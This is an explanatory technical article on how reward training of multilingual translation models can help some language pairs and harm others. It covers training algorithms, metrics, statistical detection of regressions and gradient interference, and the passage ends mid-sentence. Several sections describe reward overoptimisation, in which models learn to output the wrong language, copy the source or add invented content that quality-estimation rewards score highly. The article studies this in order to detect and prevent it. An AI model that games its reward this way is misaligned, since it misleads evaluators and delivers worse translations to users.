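# When reward training of translation models helps some languages and harms others

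## How translation models are trained on rewards

Machine translation systems automatically convert text from one language into another. Many current systems are large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A single model often handles dozens of languages. The system with the widest coverage so far, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), was extended to more than 1,600 languages.

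A multilingual translation model usually has one set of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. It uses the same weights to translate into Swahili as into Korean, and only the prompt differs. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026), which describes a family of open translation models, recommends a prompt that names the source and target languages and gives a code for each. Sharing weights lets a language with little text benefit from training in others. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it can also be negative, meaning that training in one language makes the model worse at another.

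The basic unit is the translation direction, an ordered pair of source and target language. Japanese to English and English to Japanese are separate directions, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Forty-six languages make 2,070 directions. Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) drew reward-training examples from 192 of them in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*.

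### From raw text to reward training

During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This text contains much more of some languages than others. The Llama 2 model used in several translation experiments, for example, learned mostly from English. Some developers then train the model further for translation. Alastruey and colleagues continued pretraining a Llama 3 model for up to 50,000 steps on a mixture of single-language documents, each starting with the name of its language, and documents paired with their translations.

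Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model on source sentences paired with example translations, raising the probability of each example. Humans wrote some of these translations and other models wrote the rest. For TranslateGemma, Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 128 candidate translations of each selected source text, then picked the best with an automatic metric, MetricX. The target was up to 10,000 examples per language pair. MetricX later served as one of the rewards, so the model had already trained on translations that MetricX scored highly before reward training began.

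In reward training, the model translates source sentences, a scoring function rates the translations, and training makes high-scoring translations more likely. If the scoring function doesn't need a human translation for comparison, this stage can run on source text alone, which is a large part of the method's appeal for languages with few existing translations. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two million sentence pairs for supervised fine-tuning in their high-resource setting, but only 85,000 untranslated sentences for the reward stage.

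Developers also choose which sentences to use in reward training, and their choice affects languages differently. Google used its human-translated data for lower-resource languages in SFT but not in reward training. Han and colleagues discarded every sentence whose sampled translations scored very low or very high on average, or differed too little in score, which cut 263,982 examples to 31,572. A translation direction that the model handles very badly can lose most of its examples under such a rule. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, instead selected whole directions of middling difficulty and sampled 250 sentences from each.

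### What stands in for human judgement

A reward model gives a translation a score meant to predict human judgement. In chatbot training, developers typically collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit the reward model to them. In translation, "human feedback" usually means ratings that professional translators gave to the output of older systems, often for the annual evaluation campaigns of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Researchers trained a metric to reproduce those ratings, and developers now reuse the metric as a reward, so no person needs to look at the new model's translations while it trains. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, and that researchers on each side repeat the other's mistakes because they seldom cite one another.

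Many of these metrics perform quality estimation (QE), scoring a translation from the source text alone, without a human reference translation. COMETKiwi, one of the most common, was trained on quality scores from professional translators (*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, 2026). One of TranslateGemma's five rewards was trained on WMT error annotations from 2020 to 2023. Such ratings are expensive and exist for few languages. Alastruey and colleagues describe their collection, which spans 161 translation directions, as the largest by language coverage. For languages without ratings, a metric extrapolates from the languages that have them.

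Some training recipes use other kinds of reward. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model from the Hunyuan family that was trained with a language model grading each output for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. In *SSR-Zero* (2025), the model being trained grades its own translations. Other recipes also include an older type of score that counts the words or characters an output shares with a reference translation.

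Early experiments in the 2010s mostly simulated feedback with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and the few trials with real people were small. In one, an online retailer's customers supplied 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles, but the system failed to learn from them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. They asked 16 university students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale, corrected for each rater's habits, and trained a small network to predict the ratings. Using that network's predictions as the reward improved translation by more than one BLEU point. They also said that nobody had yet used quality estimation (QE) to reinforce a translation system directly.

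Quality estimation (QE) models improved as human ratings accumulated, and in 2024 He and colleagues used them as rewards for training translation models. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained translation models with a group-based form of reinforcement learning that had worked well in mathematics. By August 2026, when Han and colleagues published their training recipe for 46 languages, several released families of translation models had used the same algorithm.

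### The objective and three ways to pursue it

Most of these methods pursue some version of one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a translation that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces for it, and $r$ is the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the outputs.

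In a multilingual run, $D$ mixes prompts from many directions and the reward term averages over them, so a large gain in one direction can offset a loss in another. The KL penalty averages over the same prompts, so it directly constrains the model only in directions that the training set contains.

*Best-of-k selection.* RAFT (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) is the simplest of the algorithms. For each prompt, the model samples $k$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the best one. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Only the ranking among the $k$ candidates matters, so the scale of the reward has no effect. He and colleagues used eight candidates per sentence and batches of 1,024 sentences. Dong and colleagues treat the KL penalty as optional.

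*Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).* This algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model for mathematics. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each output receives an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Clipping removes the benefit of changing a token's probability too much in one update, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) needed another network to predict the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO avoids the memory use of this extra network by computing the baseline from the group's rewards.

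Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences in reward count as much as large ones. Suppose four translations of a sentence into German score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and four into Icelandic score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. Both groups get the same advantages, about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the small differences are noise, the model trains on them as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. The filter of Han and colleagues guards against this by dropping groups with a standard deviation under 0.05. A reward model that rates all Icelandic output too high or too low does no damage by that alone, since each translation is compared only with others of the same sentence into the same language.

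*Direct preference optimization (DPO).* Rafailov and colleagues showed how to reach the same objective without a separate reward model or fresh samples. The training data are pairs, each with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ for the same prompt. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives to an output $y$ and the probability that the reference model gives to it. The method then minimises

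$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, always measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly get more weight. In translation a pair can come from a metric's ranking or from human corrections of machine output; *StalePO* (2026) applies preference optimisation to old corrections of that kind.

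Developers differ most in how tightly they hold the model to its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.01. Feng and colleagues set it to zero because they found that the penalty limited the model's exploration of different response lengths, and He and colleagues left the KL term out of their objective. Han and colleagues kept the penalty and added a second restraint after training by averaging the weights of the SFT model and the reward-trained model equally. Compared with the reward-trained model, the averaged model recovered 2.8 to 4.2 points of word overlap with reference translations but scored about half a point lower on a learned metric. When two experiments disagree about harm, the reason may be that one model drifted further from its starting point.

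### Overoptimisation and off-target output

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. It happens because a reward model predicts human judgement imperfectly and training favours outputs with high scores, even when those scores are wrong.

He and colleagues give an example from Chinese-to-English translation, a line about how to drink Red Label whisky. Their QE model scored a correct English translation at 2.84, a German translation at 4.58, and an English version that added five invented rules of responsible drinking at 5.60. Errors like these may be rare at first. But when they score highest among the candidates, the translation model trains on them and produces more of them, so more appear among the candidates in the next round.

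The German sentence is an example of off-target output, which is output in a language other than the one requested. This includes a plain copy of the source. Liu and colleagues found that training on QE scores could lead a model to repeat its input in certain translation directions, and that a QE model could give such a copy a perfect score. The common remedy is to check the output with a language identifier before assigning the reward. He and colleagues exclude wrong-language candidates from selection, Han and colleagues give them a reward of zero, and Liu and colleagues give them −25, the metric's lowest possible score. Such a check stops only the errors it can detect. He and colleagues concede that invented content is hard to detect and that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text.

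### Three grades of failure

The claim that reward training "helps some languages and harms others" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. For two translation directions, A and B, we can compare quality in each before and after reward training.

*Uneven gain* means that neither direction gets worse, but B improves less than A. This may happen because B had fewer training examples, a less accurate reward model or less room to improve. Speakers of B's target language may have reason to call this unfair, but their translations are no worse than before.

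*Regression within a mixture* means that developers train on directions A and B together, and A improves while B gets worse. The average can hide this. If three directions gain two points each and a fourth loses three, the mean still rises by 0.75. B's users are worse off, but A may not be the cause. If the reward model misjudges translations into B's target language, the translation model may have learned its errors from B's own training sentences, and would have learned them even without A in the mixture.

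*Cross-direction harm* means that training only on one translation direction, A, lowers translation quality in another, B. The training set contains no sentences from B and no reward model scores translations in B, so a faulty reward for B cannot explain the drop. If the drop is larger than the variation between repeated runs, training on A caused it by changing the weights that both directions share.

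Only cross-direction harm is a causal claim that one language pair damages another. Uneven gain and regression within a mixture describe outcomes, and each could have several causes. If a model trained only on direction A gets worse at direction B, A may not be especially harmful, because almost any reward training might disturb B. Training a second copy of the model on a third direction would show whether A is especially harmful. An experimenter can also remove A from a mixture and check whether B recovers.

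Experiments with the necessary design, which trains on some language pairs and tests on others, are less common than multilingual runs that report a table of results at the end. Feng and colleagues used this design when they trained only on translation between English and Chinese, then tested English to Japanese, German to English and German to Chinese.

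## How to detect that one language pair got worse

Uneven gain, regression within a mixture and cross-direction harm all depend on how much quality changes in a single translation direction between two versions of a model. The earlier version should be the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) from which reward training started, usually the model after SFT. Comparing the final model with the original pretrained model would mix the effects of SFT with those of reward training.

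Both versions translate the same test sentences with the same prompt and decoding method, the procedure for choosing each token. The test should cover every direction that users may need, including directions absent from the training set, and the sentences must be new to both versions. Many multilingual tests use FLORES, a collection of sentences with human translations in more than a hundred languages. Liu and colleagues searched their training text for close matches with FLORES to avoid training on test sentences. In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 24,314 source sentences from FLORES-200 for preference training, so those sentences could not fairly test their model.

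For each direction $d$, let $S_d$ be the average score over the test sentences. The difference is

$$\Delta_d = S_d(\text{after}) - S_d(\text{before}),$$

with the sign reversed for metrics on which lower is better. Besides the mean of these differences, an evaluation needs the full list, the worst direction and the share of directions that fell. The following scores are a constructed example, not results from any experiment.

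| Direction | Before rewards | After rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 84.0 | 86.0 | +2.0 |
| German to English | 83.0 | 84.5 | +1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 82.0 | 84.0 | +2.0 |
| Japanese to English | 78.0 | 79.0 | +1.0 |
| English to Icelandic | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 |
| Mean | 80.6 | 81.3 | +0.7 |

The mean rises by 0.7 points, the worst direction loses 3.0, and one direction in five falls. The mean can also influence which model a developer keeps. He et al. saved several checkpoints during training and chose among them by their development-set scores. A developer who chooses by the average score may keep a checkpoint that is poor for Icelandic.

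### What each instrument misses

Word-overlap scores are the oldest tools for detecting a decline. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. spBLEU does the same after splitting text with one tokenizer for all languages, which helps with languages such as Chinese and Lao that don't put spaces between words. chrF counts shared character sequences, so a correct word with the wrong ending gets partial credit. These scores need no human ratings, and a translation in the wrong language usually scores badly because it shares little with the reference.

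Metrics such as spBLEU compare wording rather than meaning. A missing "not" lowers the score very little, but a good paraphrase can lower it a lot. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) points out that when references share a single style, different but equally accurate translations get no credit. Reward training can change a model's phrasing throughout, so a fall in spBLEU afterward may reflect damage or only different word choices. The reference may also be the weaker translation. According to *REBEAL* (2026), human references are no longer the best translations, and metrics do not detect this.

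Learned metrics tolerate paraphrase better. COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into numerical representations and predicts a human rating from them. xCOMET also marks where it detects errors. MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better, but Liu and colleagues reverse the sign. BLEURT compares the translation only with the reference. COMET, xCOMET and MetricX also have QE versions, which developers commonly use as rewards.

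Even with a reference translation, a learned metric can fail to penalize output in the wrong language. He et al. trained NLLB-200-1.3B on four directions involving Ukrainian, using best-of-k selection without a language check. The model's average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, which would have looked like a success on its own, but its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. When they read the translations, they found severe off-target errors, meaning output in the wrong language.

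An LLM judge is a general language model that receives rating instructions in its prompt. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the source, the translation and the reference, and used it to score translations for all FLORES languages, including those that xCOMET and MetricX do not support. But LLM judges tend to give higher scores to text from their own model family. If the judge is a commercial model, other researchers may be unable to repeat the evaluation later.

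Researchers check all of these against human ratings. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and classify it by type and severity. In Google's version, a minor error adds 1 penalty point and a major error adds 5, up to a maximum of 25 per sentence. The shared list of error types makes scores largely comparable across languages, but the work is slow and expensive. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT has adopted, takes less work. Annotators mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give the whole translation a score from 0 to 100.

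A simpler method suits before-and-after comparisons. Liu and colleagues showed annotators one translation from the original model and one from the trained model, in random order, and asked which was better or whether they were equal. This shows clearly whether quality rose or fell, but not by how much. Software such as *Pearmut* (2026) aims to make human evaluation easier, but nobody rates a thousand translation directions by hand. Evaluators have to screen all directions with automatic scores, and people can then check the ones that look worse, along with a few that look fine.

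### How large a difference matters

A one-point difference in BLEU means something very different from a one-point difference in COMET. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) makes metrics comparable by using human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each metric, it estimates how large the score gap between two systems must be before human raters agree, at a given rate, on which system is better.

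| Metric | Gap for 80% agreement | Gap for 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.34 | never reached |
| spBLEU | 2.46 | 5.57 |
| chrF | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.24 | 1.99 |

These thresholds are averages over many languages, and almost none of the systems were large language models. A gain of 2 points in BLEU, which measures word overlap, matched human raters' judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. Comparing a model before and after reward training looks like the first case, provided that training has not changed the model's style too much.

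### Checking the language and the length

The language consistency rate is the share of outputs that a language identifier places in the requested language:

$$c_d = \frac{\text{number of outputs identified as the target language}}{\text{number of test sentences}}.$$

For metrics that overlook the language of the output, Liu and colleagues apply the same penalty in evaluation as in their reward: off-target output receives the metric's minimum score. They mark the penalised versions with an asterisk, as in xCOMET\* and MetricX\*. If $q_d$ is the average score of the outputs in the right language and $s_{\min}$ is the minimum, then the penalised score is

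$$S_d^{*} = c_d\,q_d + (1-c_d)\,s_{\min}.$$

The penalised score therefore mixes language consistency and translation quality, which can move in opposite directions. In the constructed example, suppose that the Icelandic scores of 76 and 73 cover only outputs that are in Icelandic, and that reward training raised the consistency rate from 90% to 100%. If outputs in the wrong language score the minimum of zero, the penalised score rises from 68.4 to 73.0. Users now always get Icelandic, which is an improvement, but the Icelandic itself is worse. Reporting $c_d$ and $q_d$ separately shows both changes. The fairest comparison of $q_d$ uses only the sentences that both versions translated into the right language.

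To check for added or missing content, He and colleagues divide the length of the translation by that of the source and flag ratios outside an acceptable range. Liu and colleagues instead compare the average output length with the reference average of 62 tokens. Their starting model averaged 83 tokens, and their full training method reduced this to 65. Training on the QE score alone reduced it to 40, but 92% of those outputs were in the wrong language. Some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content, so part of the drop may come from the change of language rather than missing content. An average can also look normal when half the translations are too long and half are too short, so the spread matters too.

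Language identifiers also make mistakes, both in languages with very little text and between closely related languages such as Croatian and Bosnian. Liu and colleagues found that GlotLID, an identifier covering more than 1,600 languages, performed poorly on translations that mixed two languages, so they added a second tool that masks the foreign passages before GlotLID labels the rest. Running an identifier on the human references gives a rough error rate for each language. If only 80% of the references in a language pass, a consistency rate of 80% for that language is not evidence of a problem with the model.

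### Why the reward cannot judge its own result

A rising reward does not show that translation has improved, because training can overoptimise the reward. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to build a system and to evaluate it.

They studied two cases. In the first, they trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked the examples at random for one copy and used a different QE metric to pick them for each of three others. In English-to-Chinese translation, each of those three models scored best on the metric that had picked its data. By most metrics, filtered data still beat random data, so interference mainly obscured which filter was best.

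The second case was more severe. Tower, a translation model, produced 20 candidates for each sentence, and minimum Bayes risk decoding selected the one that agreed best with the others according to a metric. For English to Chinese, using COMET as that metric raised the COMET score from 87.22 under ordinary decoding to 88.38, but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. By the thresholds of Kocmi and colleagues, people should agree with COMET that the translations improved more than nine times out of ten when the gain is that large. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high here, because the thresholds are meant for metrics that had no part in producing the translations.

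Switching to another learned metric offers limited protection. xCOMET and MetricX also improved in this experiment, although neither was used to choose translations. Learned metrics have similar designs and training data, so they can share errors. LLM judges showed the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. When a judge called Prometheus 2 was used to choose the translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET and chrF both fell. Human ratings confirm the problem. At WMT 2024, a Tower system that used COMET in this way ranked first in all eleven language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. The falls in BLEU and chrF are weaker evidence, since these scores also penalise harmless rewording.

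Pombal and colleagues did not test preference training, but they expected interference to distort scores less through training than through direct selection. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that it still matters. Their reward combined MetricX with a bonus for covering every source word. As they raised the weight of the bonus from 0 to 20, average spBLEU improved from 12.88 to 19.71, while MetricX\* worsened from −4.38 to −5.27 and xCOMET\* fell from 73.58 to 72.53. xCOMET worsened along with MetricX even though it was not part of the reward. Liu and colleagues trusted spBLEU, but a developer who trusted xCOMET would have chosen a much smaller bonus.

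A held-out metric is an evaluation score that was not used as a reward and shares as little training data as possible with the reward. The second condition is harder to meet. Cui and colleagues used COMET-type models to build their preference data, then evaluated with COMET and BLEURT. BLEURT is the more independent of the two, but Pombal and colleagues found that its sentence scores correlate with COMET's at 0.75. Kocmi and colleagues recommend adding a metric of a different type and being cautious with any metric used in training, but their preferred main metric, COMETKiwi, is itself a common reward.

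Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the affected scores by predicting, from other metrics, what COMET would have given without interference. Across all comparisons involving the Tower system, agreement with human rankings was 0.8278 with the correction and 0.8277 without it. The gain was somewhat larger among the best systems, from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Replacing COMET with xCOMET or MetricX did not help. So a claim that no direction got worse needs at least one score of a different kind, and preferably some human ratings. The distortion was stronger in English to Chinese than in the other three directions they tested, so interference could hide a loss in one direction while scores for the others stay roughly accurate.

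### False alarms across many directions

Liu and colleagues report results for 1,414 translation directions. If training had changed nothing and an evaluator tested each direction for a fall in quality at the usual 5% threshold, about 71 directions (5% of 1,414) would still appear to have got worse. A two-sided test would give the same number of false alarms, but about half would be apparent gains.

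The summary figures have the same problem. Even if nothing had changed, random variation would make about half the differences negative, so the share of directions that got worse should include only drops larger than the noise. The result for the worst direction is also misleading, because it is the most extreme of many noisy numbers. With 1,414 independent differences and a typical error of half a point, the lowest would show a loss of about 1.7 points by chance. Testing again on a second set of sentences can show whether a loss is real, because a loss caused by chance should mostly disappear.

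Two standard corrections deal with the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of directions, giving about 0.000035 here. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but will miss many moderate losses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the directions flagged. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

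$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and flags the first $k$ directions. With $q=0.05$, about one flagged direction in twenty should be a false alarm. This suits a first screening, after which people can look at the flagged translations.

Neither correction makes the directions independent. All directions into Swahili use the same Swahili references, so an odd set of references can produce false alarms in several directions at once. Adding sentences to the test set also shrinks p-values while the score gap stays about the same, as Kocmi and colleagues showed, so a large enough test can make a trivial loss statistically significant. Below about 500 sentences, the gap itself becomes less stable.

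A test over sentences can show only that this particular trained model is worse in a translation direction. Training again with a different random seed might produce losses in other directions, so an experimenter has to repeat the training to show that the method harms a given direction.

### Comparing scores between languages

An evaluator has to compare score differences across languages to name the worst direction, but learned metrics don't use the same scale in every language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) demonstrates this with translations of known quality. It used GPT-4o to insert major errors, such as omissions or mistranslations, into FLORES references in nine languages, and native speakers rejected the unsuitable errors. It then combined the remaining errors to make translations with one to five major errors each, so translations with the same number should receive the same MQM score in every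 language.

Automatic scores differed widely between languages, even for translations with the same number of major errors. xCOMET gave German translations with one major error an average of 91.45, and Lao translations with one major error 63.72. COMET gave Sinhala translations with two errors 89.30, higher than the 86.49 it gave French translations with one.

Before-and-after comparisons remove a constant offset of this kind, because it affects both scores equally, but they don't remove differences in sensitivity. The table below, calculated from the averages in *XQ-MEval*, shows how much the score drops when a translation goes from one major error to two.

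| Target language | COMET | xCOMET | BLEURT | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| French | 6.1 | 16.1 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Lao | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Sinhala | 3.2 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 10.8 |

The same additional error lowers the COMET score about half as much in Sinhala as in German, but lowers the xCOMET score twice as much. An evaluator who ranked translation directions by these scores could therefore overlook serious damage in Sinhala with COMET, or in German with xCOMET. Averaging across languages has the same flaw, since it gives more weight to the languages in which the metric is most sensitive. spBLEU looks much more even across languages, but the test was biased in its favour because every translation was a copy of the reference apart from the inserted errors. The errors were artificial, and only one reviewer checked the Lao and the Sinhala. A smaller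 check on real MQM ratings for German and Russian also found different scores for similar quality.

*XQ-MEval* proposes standardising each direction's scores by subtracting the mean $\mu_d$ of a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_d$. In a before-and-after comparison the mean cancels, so the standardised change is $\Delta_d/\sigma_d$. Standardising brought metrics slightly closer to the intended quality levels, but it needs calibration data for every direction, and the dataset covers only nine. For most languages, an evaluator can judge whether a direction's score fell, but should be wary of saying that it fell more than another's.

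### Which comparison isolates which cause

After the evaluator has confirmed a loss, its cause depends on what differed between the two models.

| Models compared, both tested on direction B | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
| SFT model, and the same model after reward training on A and B | The effect of the whole reward stage on B |
| Reward-trained model, and a model fine-tuned on translations that the same reward selected | The effect of the training method, as opposed to the reward's choices |
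| Model trained with rewards on A and B, and one trained on B alone | The effect on B of adding A |
| SFT model, and the same model after reward training on A alone | The effect on B of training on A |

The first comparison can show that a language pair got worse, but not why. The second separates the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm that uses it. Liu and colleagues built a control for this second comparison by sampling 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward.

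Comparing a model trained on translation directions A and B with one trained only on B tests whether A competes with B. If B gets worse only in joint training, adding A caused the loss, either by interfering with B or, if the total number of training examples was fixed, by leaving fewer for B. Keeping the number of B examples constant avoids this shortage, but the joint model then trains for longer and may move further from its starting point. Running the joint experiment both ways helps to separate the two causes.

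## Why a shared model can gain in one language and lose in another

Most of the proposed causes fit into one equation. Let $Q_B$ be the average true quality of a model's translations in direction B, and $R_B$ their average reward. The reward model is imperfect, so $R_B = Q_B + E_B$, where $E_B$ is its average error. The gradient $\nabla Q_B$ lists, for every weight in the model, how fast quality in B would rise if that weight increased slightly. In a multilingual run, a training step changes the weights by $\eta\sum_d w_d\nabla R_d$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_d$ is direction $d$'s share of the update. If the step is small, quality in B changes by about

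$$\Delta Q_B \approx \eta\Big[\underbrace{w_B\|\nabla Q_B\|^2}_{\text{B's own progress}}+\underbrace{w_B\,\nabla Q_B\cdot\nabla E_B}_{\text{error in B's reward}}+\underbrace{\sum_{A\neq B} w_A\,\nabla Q_B\cdot\nabla R_A}_{\text{effect of other directions}}\Big].$$

B's own progress cannot be negative, so quality in B falls only when the error in its reward, the effect of other directions, or the two together outweigh that progress. Sampling and normalisation change the shares $w_d$, and a KL penalty limits how far the model moves.

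The equation follows from calculus, but it describes one small step of plain gradient ascent. Real optimisers take thousands of steps and rescale the gradient separately for each weight. The size of each part in a real translation model has to be measured, and nobody can compute $\nabla Q_B$ directly, because true quality depends on human judgement. Researchers usually use the gradient of the loss on reference translations instead.

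### Interference between translation directions

If developers train on direction A alone, only one part of the equation remains:

$$\Delta Q_B \approx \eta\,\nabla Q_B\cdot\nabla R_A.$$

This inner product is positive when weight changes that raise A's reward also tend to raise B's quality. When it is negative, the gradients conflict and B gets worse. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

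*Gradient Vaccine* (Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the gradients of different language pairs were in translation models of 375 million parameters, trained on more than 8 billion sentence pairs between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers computed each pair's gradient on the same 3,000 sentences, so differences in content could not explain the results. Related languages had similar gradients, and the Slavic languages formed a visible cluster inside a larger European one. Gradients were less alike for translation out of English than into it, which may be related to the imbalance between the two directions in some reward-training experiments.

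They also trained a series of models on English to French plus one other direction out of English. French scores tended to be higher when the partner's gradients were more similar to those for French. In a smaller experiment they compared separate models for each direction with one joint model. The BLEU scores for translation out of English show gains and losses side by side:

| Direction | Separate models | Joint model | Difference |
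|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 41.80 | 37.24 | −4.56 |
| English to Czech | 24.76 | 20.22 | −4.54 |
| English to Hindi | 5.77 | 13.69 | +7.92 |
| English to Turkish | 9.77 | 18.77 | +9.00 |
| Mean | 20.53 | 22.48 | +1.95 |

Here the high-resource languages lost and the low-resource ones gained, although people often fear the opposite from reward training. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between languages and the model's limited capacity. One version of a remedy that adjusts each gradient towards the usual similarity for its language pair raised the English-to-French score to 38.76, recovering about a third of the loss. The recovery was partial either because conflict between gradients explains only some of the loss or because the remedy removes only some of that conflict.

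All of this concerns supervised training from scratch. Applying it to reward training is conjecture, because a large pretrained model has more spare capacity and a reward gradient differs from the gradient of a loss on reference translations. There is also evidence that interference is not the normal case. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, fine-tuned language models on increasingly diverse sets of languages and tested them in 132 translation directions. The most diverse training gave the best results, even for the language pairs that narrower training had focused on, although the benefit levelled off.

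Conflict is unlikely to be a fixed property of two languages. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes early and late layers as more language-specific and middle layers as more widely shared, and its method resolves conflicts separately in blocks of the gradient. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the gradients for French and Hindi moved from agreement to conflict during training in the first decoder layer, but from conflict to agreement in the first encoder layer, so a single figure for the whole model can be misleading. For reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and training language cause large losses in languages outside the training set.

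B can also get worse without any conflict. Suppose SFT leaves the model near a peak of quality in B, so that $\nabla Q_B$ is close to zero. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,g^{\top}H_B\,g$, where $g$ is the update and $H_B$ describes how quality in B curves. Quality curves downward near a peak, so almost any movement lowers it, and the drop grows with the square of the distance moved.

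Interference in the strict sense should depend on the partner. B should fall when its training set includes a conflicting direction, and hold steady when developers replace that direction with a compatible one and keep the amount of movement the same. If every partner does similar damage, curvature is the better explanation. A more direct test removes the conflicting part of A's gradient before each step, using the projection

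$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\,g_B \quad\text{whenever } g_A\cdot g_B<0,$$

and checks whether B recovers. The test is only as good as $g_B$. If $g_B$ comes from a faulty reward for B, the projection protects the reward and may leave quality exposed.

### Uneven errors in the reward

The term labelled "error in B's reward" does not depend on a second language. It is negative when changes that increase the reward model's error also lower translation quality. If this effect is larger than B's own progress, training on B's sentences makes B worse. A constant error has zero gradient, so the effect depends on how the error varies among the translations the model might produce.

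The simplest case is random error unrelated to quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work it out for a score $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed. A translation with score $\hat x$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

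The fraction is the share of any score gain that reflects true quality. Suppose true quality has a variance of 4 in both German and Icelandic, and the error has a variance of 1 in German and 12 in Icelandic. Selecting translations that score 2 points above average then raises true quality by 1.6 points in German and 0.5 in Icelandic. Both languages improve, so independent noise of this kind makes the gains uneven but never causes a regression.

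A regression requires the error to change character as the model changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to associate longer answers with better ones. The association holds in its training data, but a model that keeps lengthening its answers leaves the range in which it is true. To observe the full course of such a failure, they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As reinforcement learning pushed a language model towards higher scores from the small reward models, scores from the large one first rose and then fell. If $s$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, their curve for true quality is

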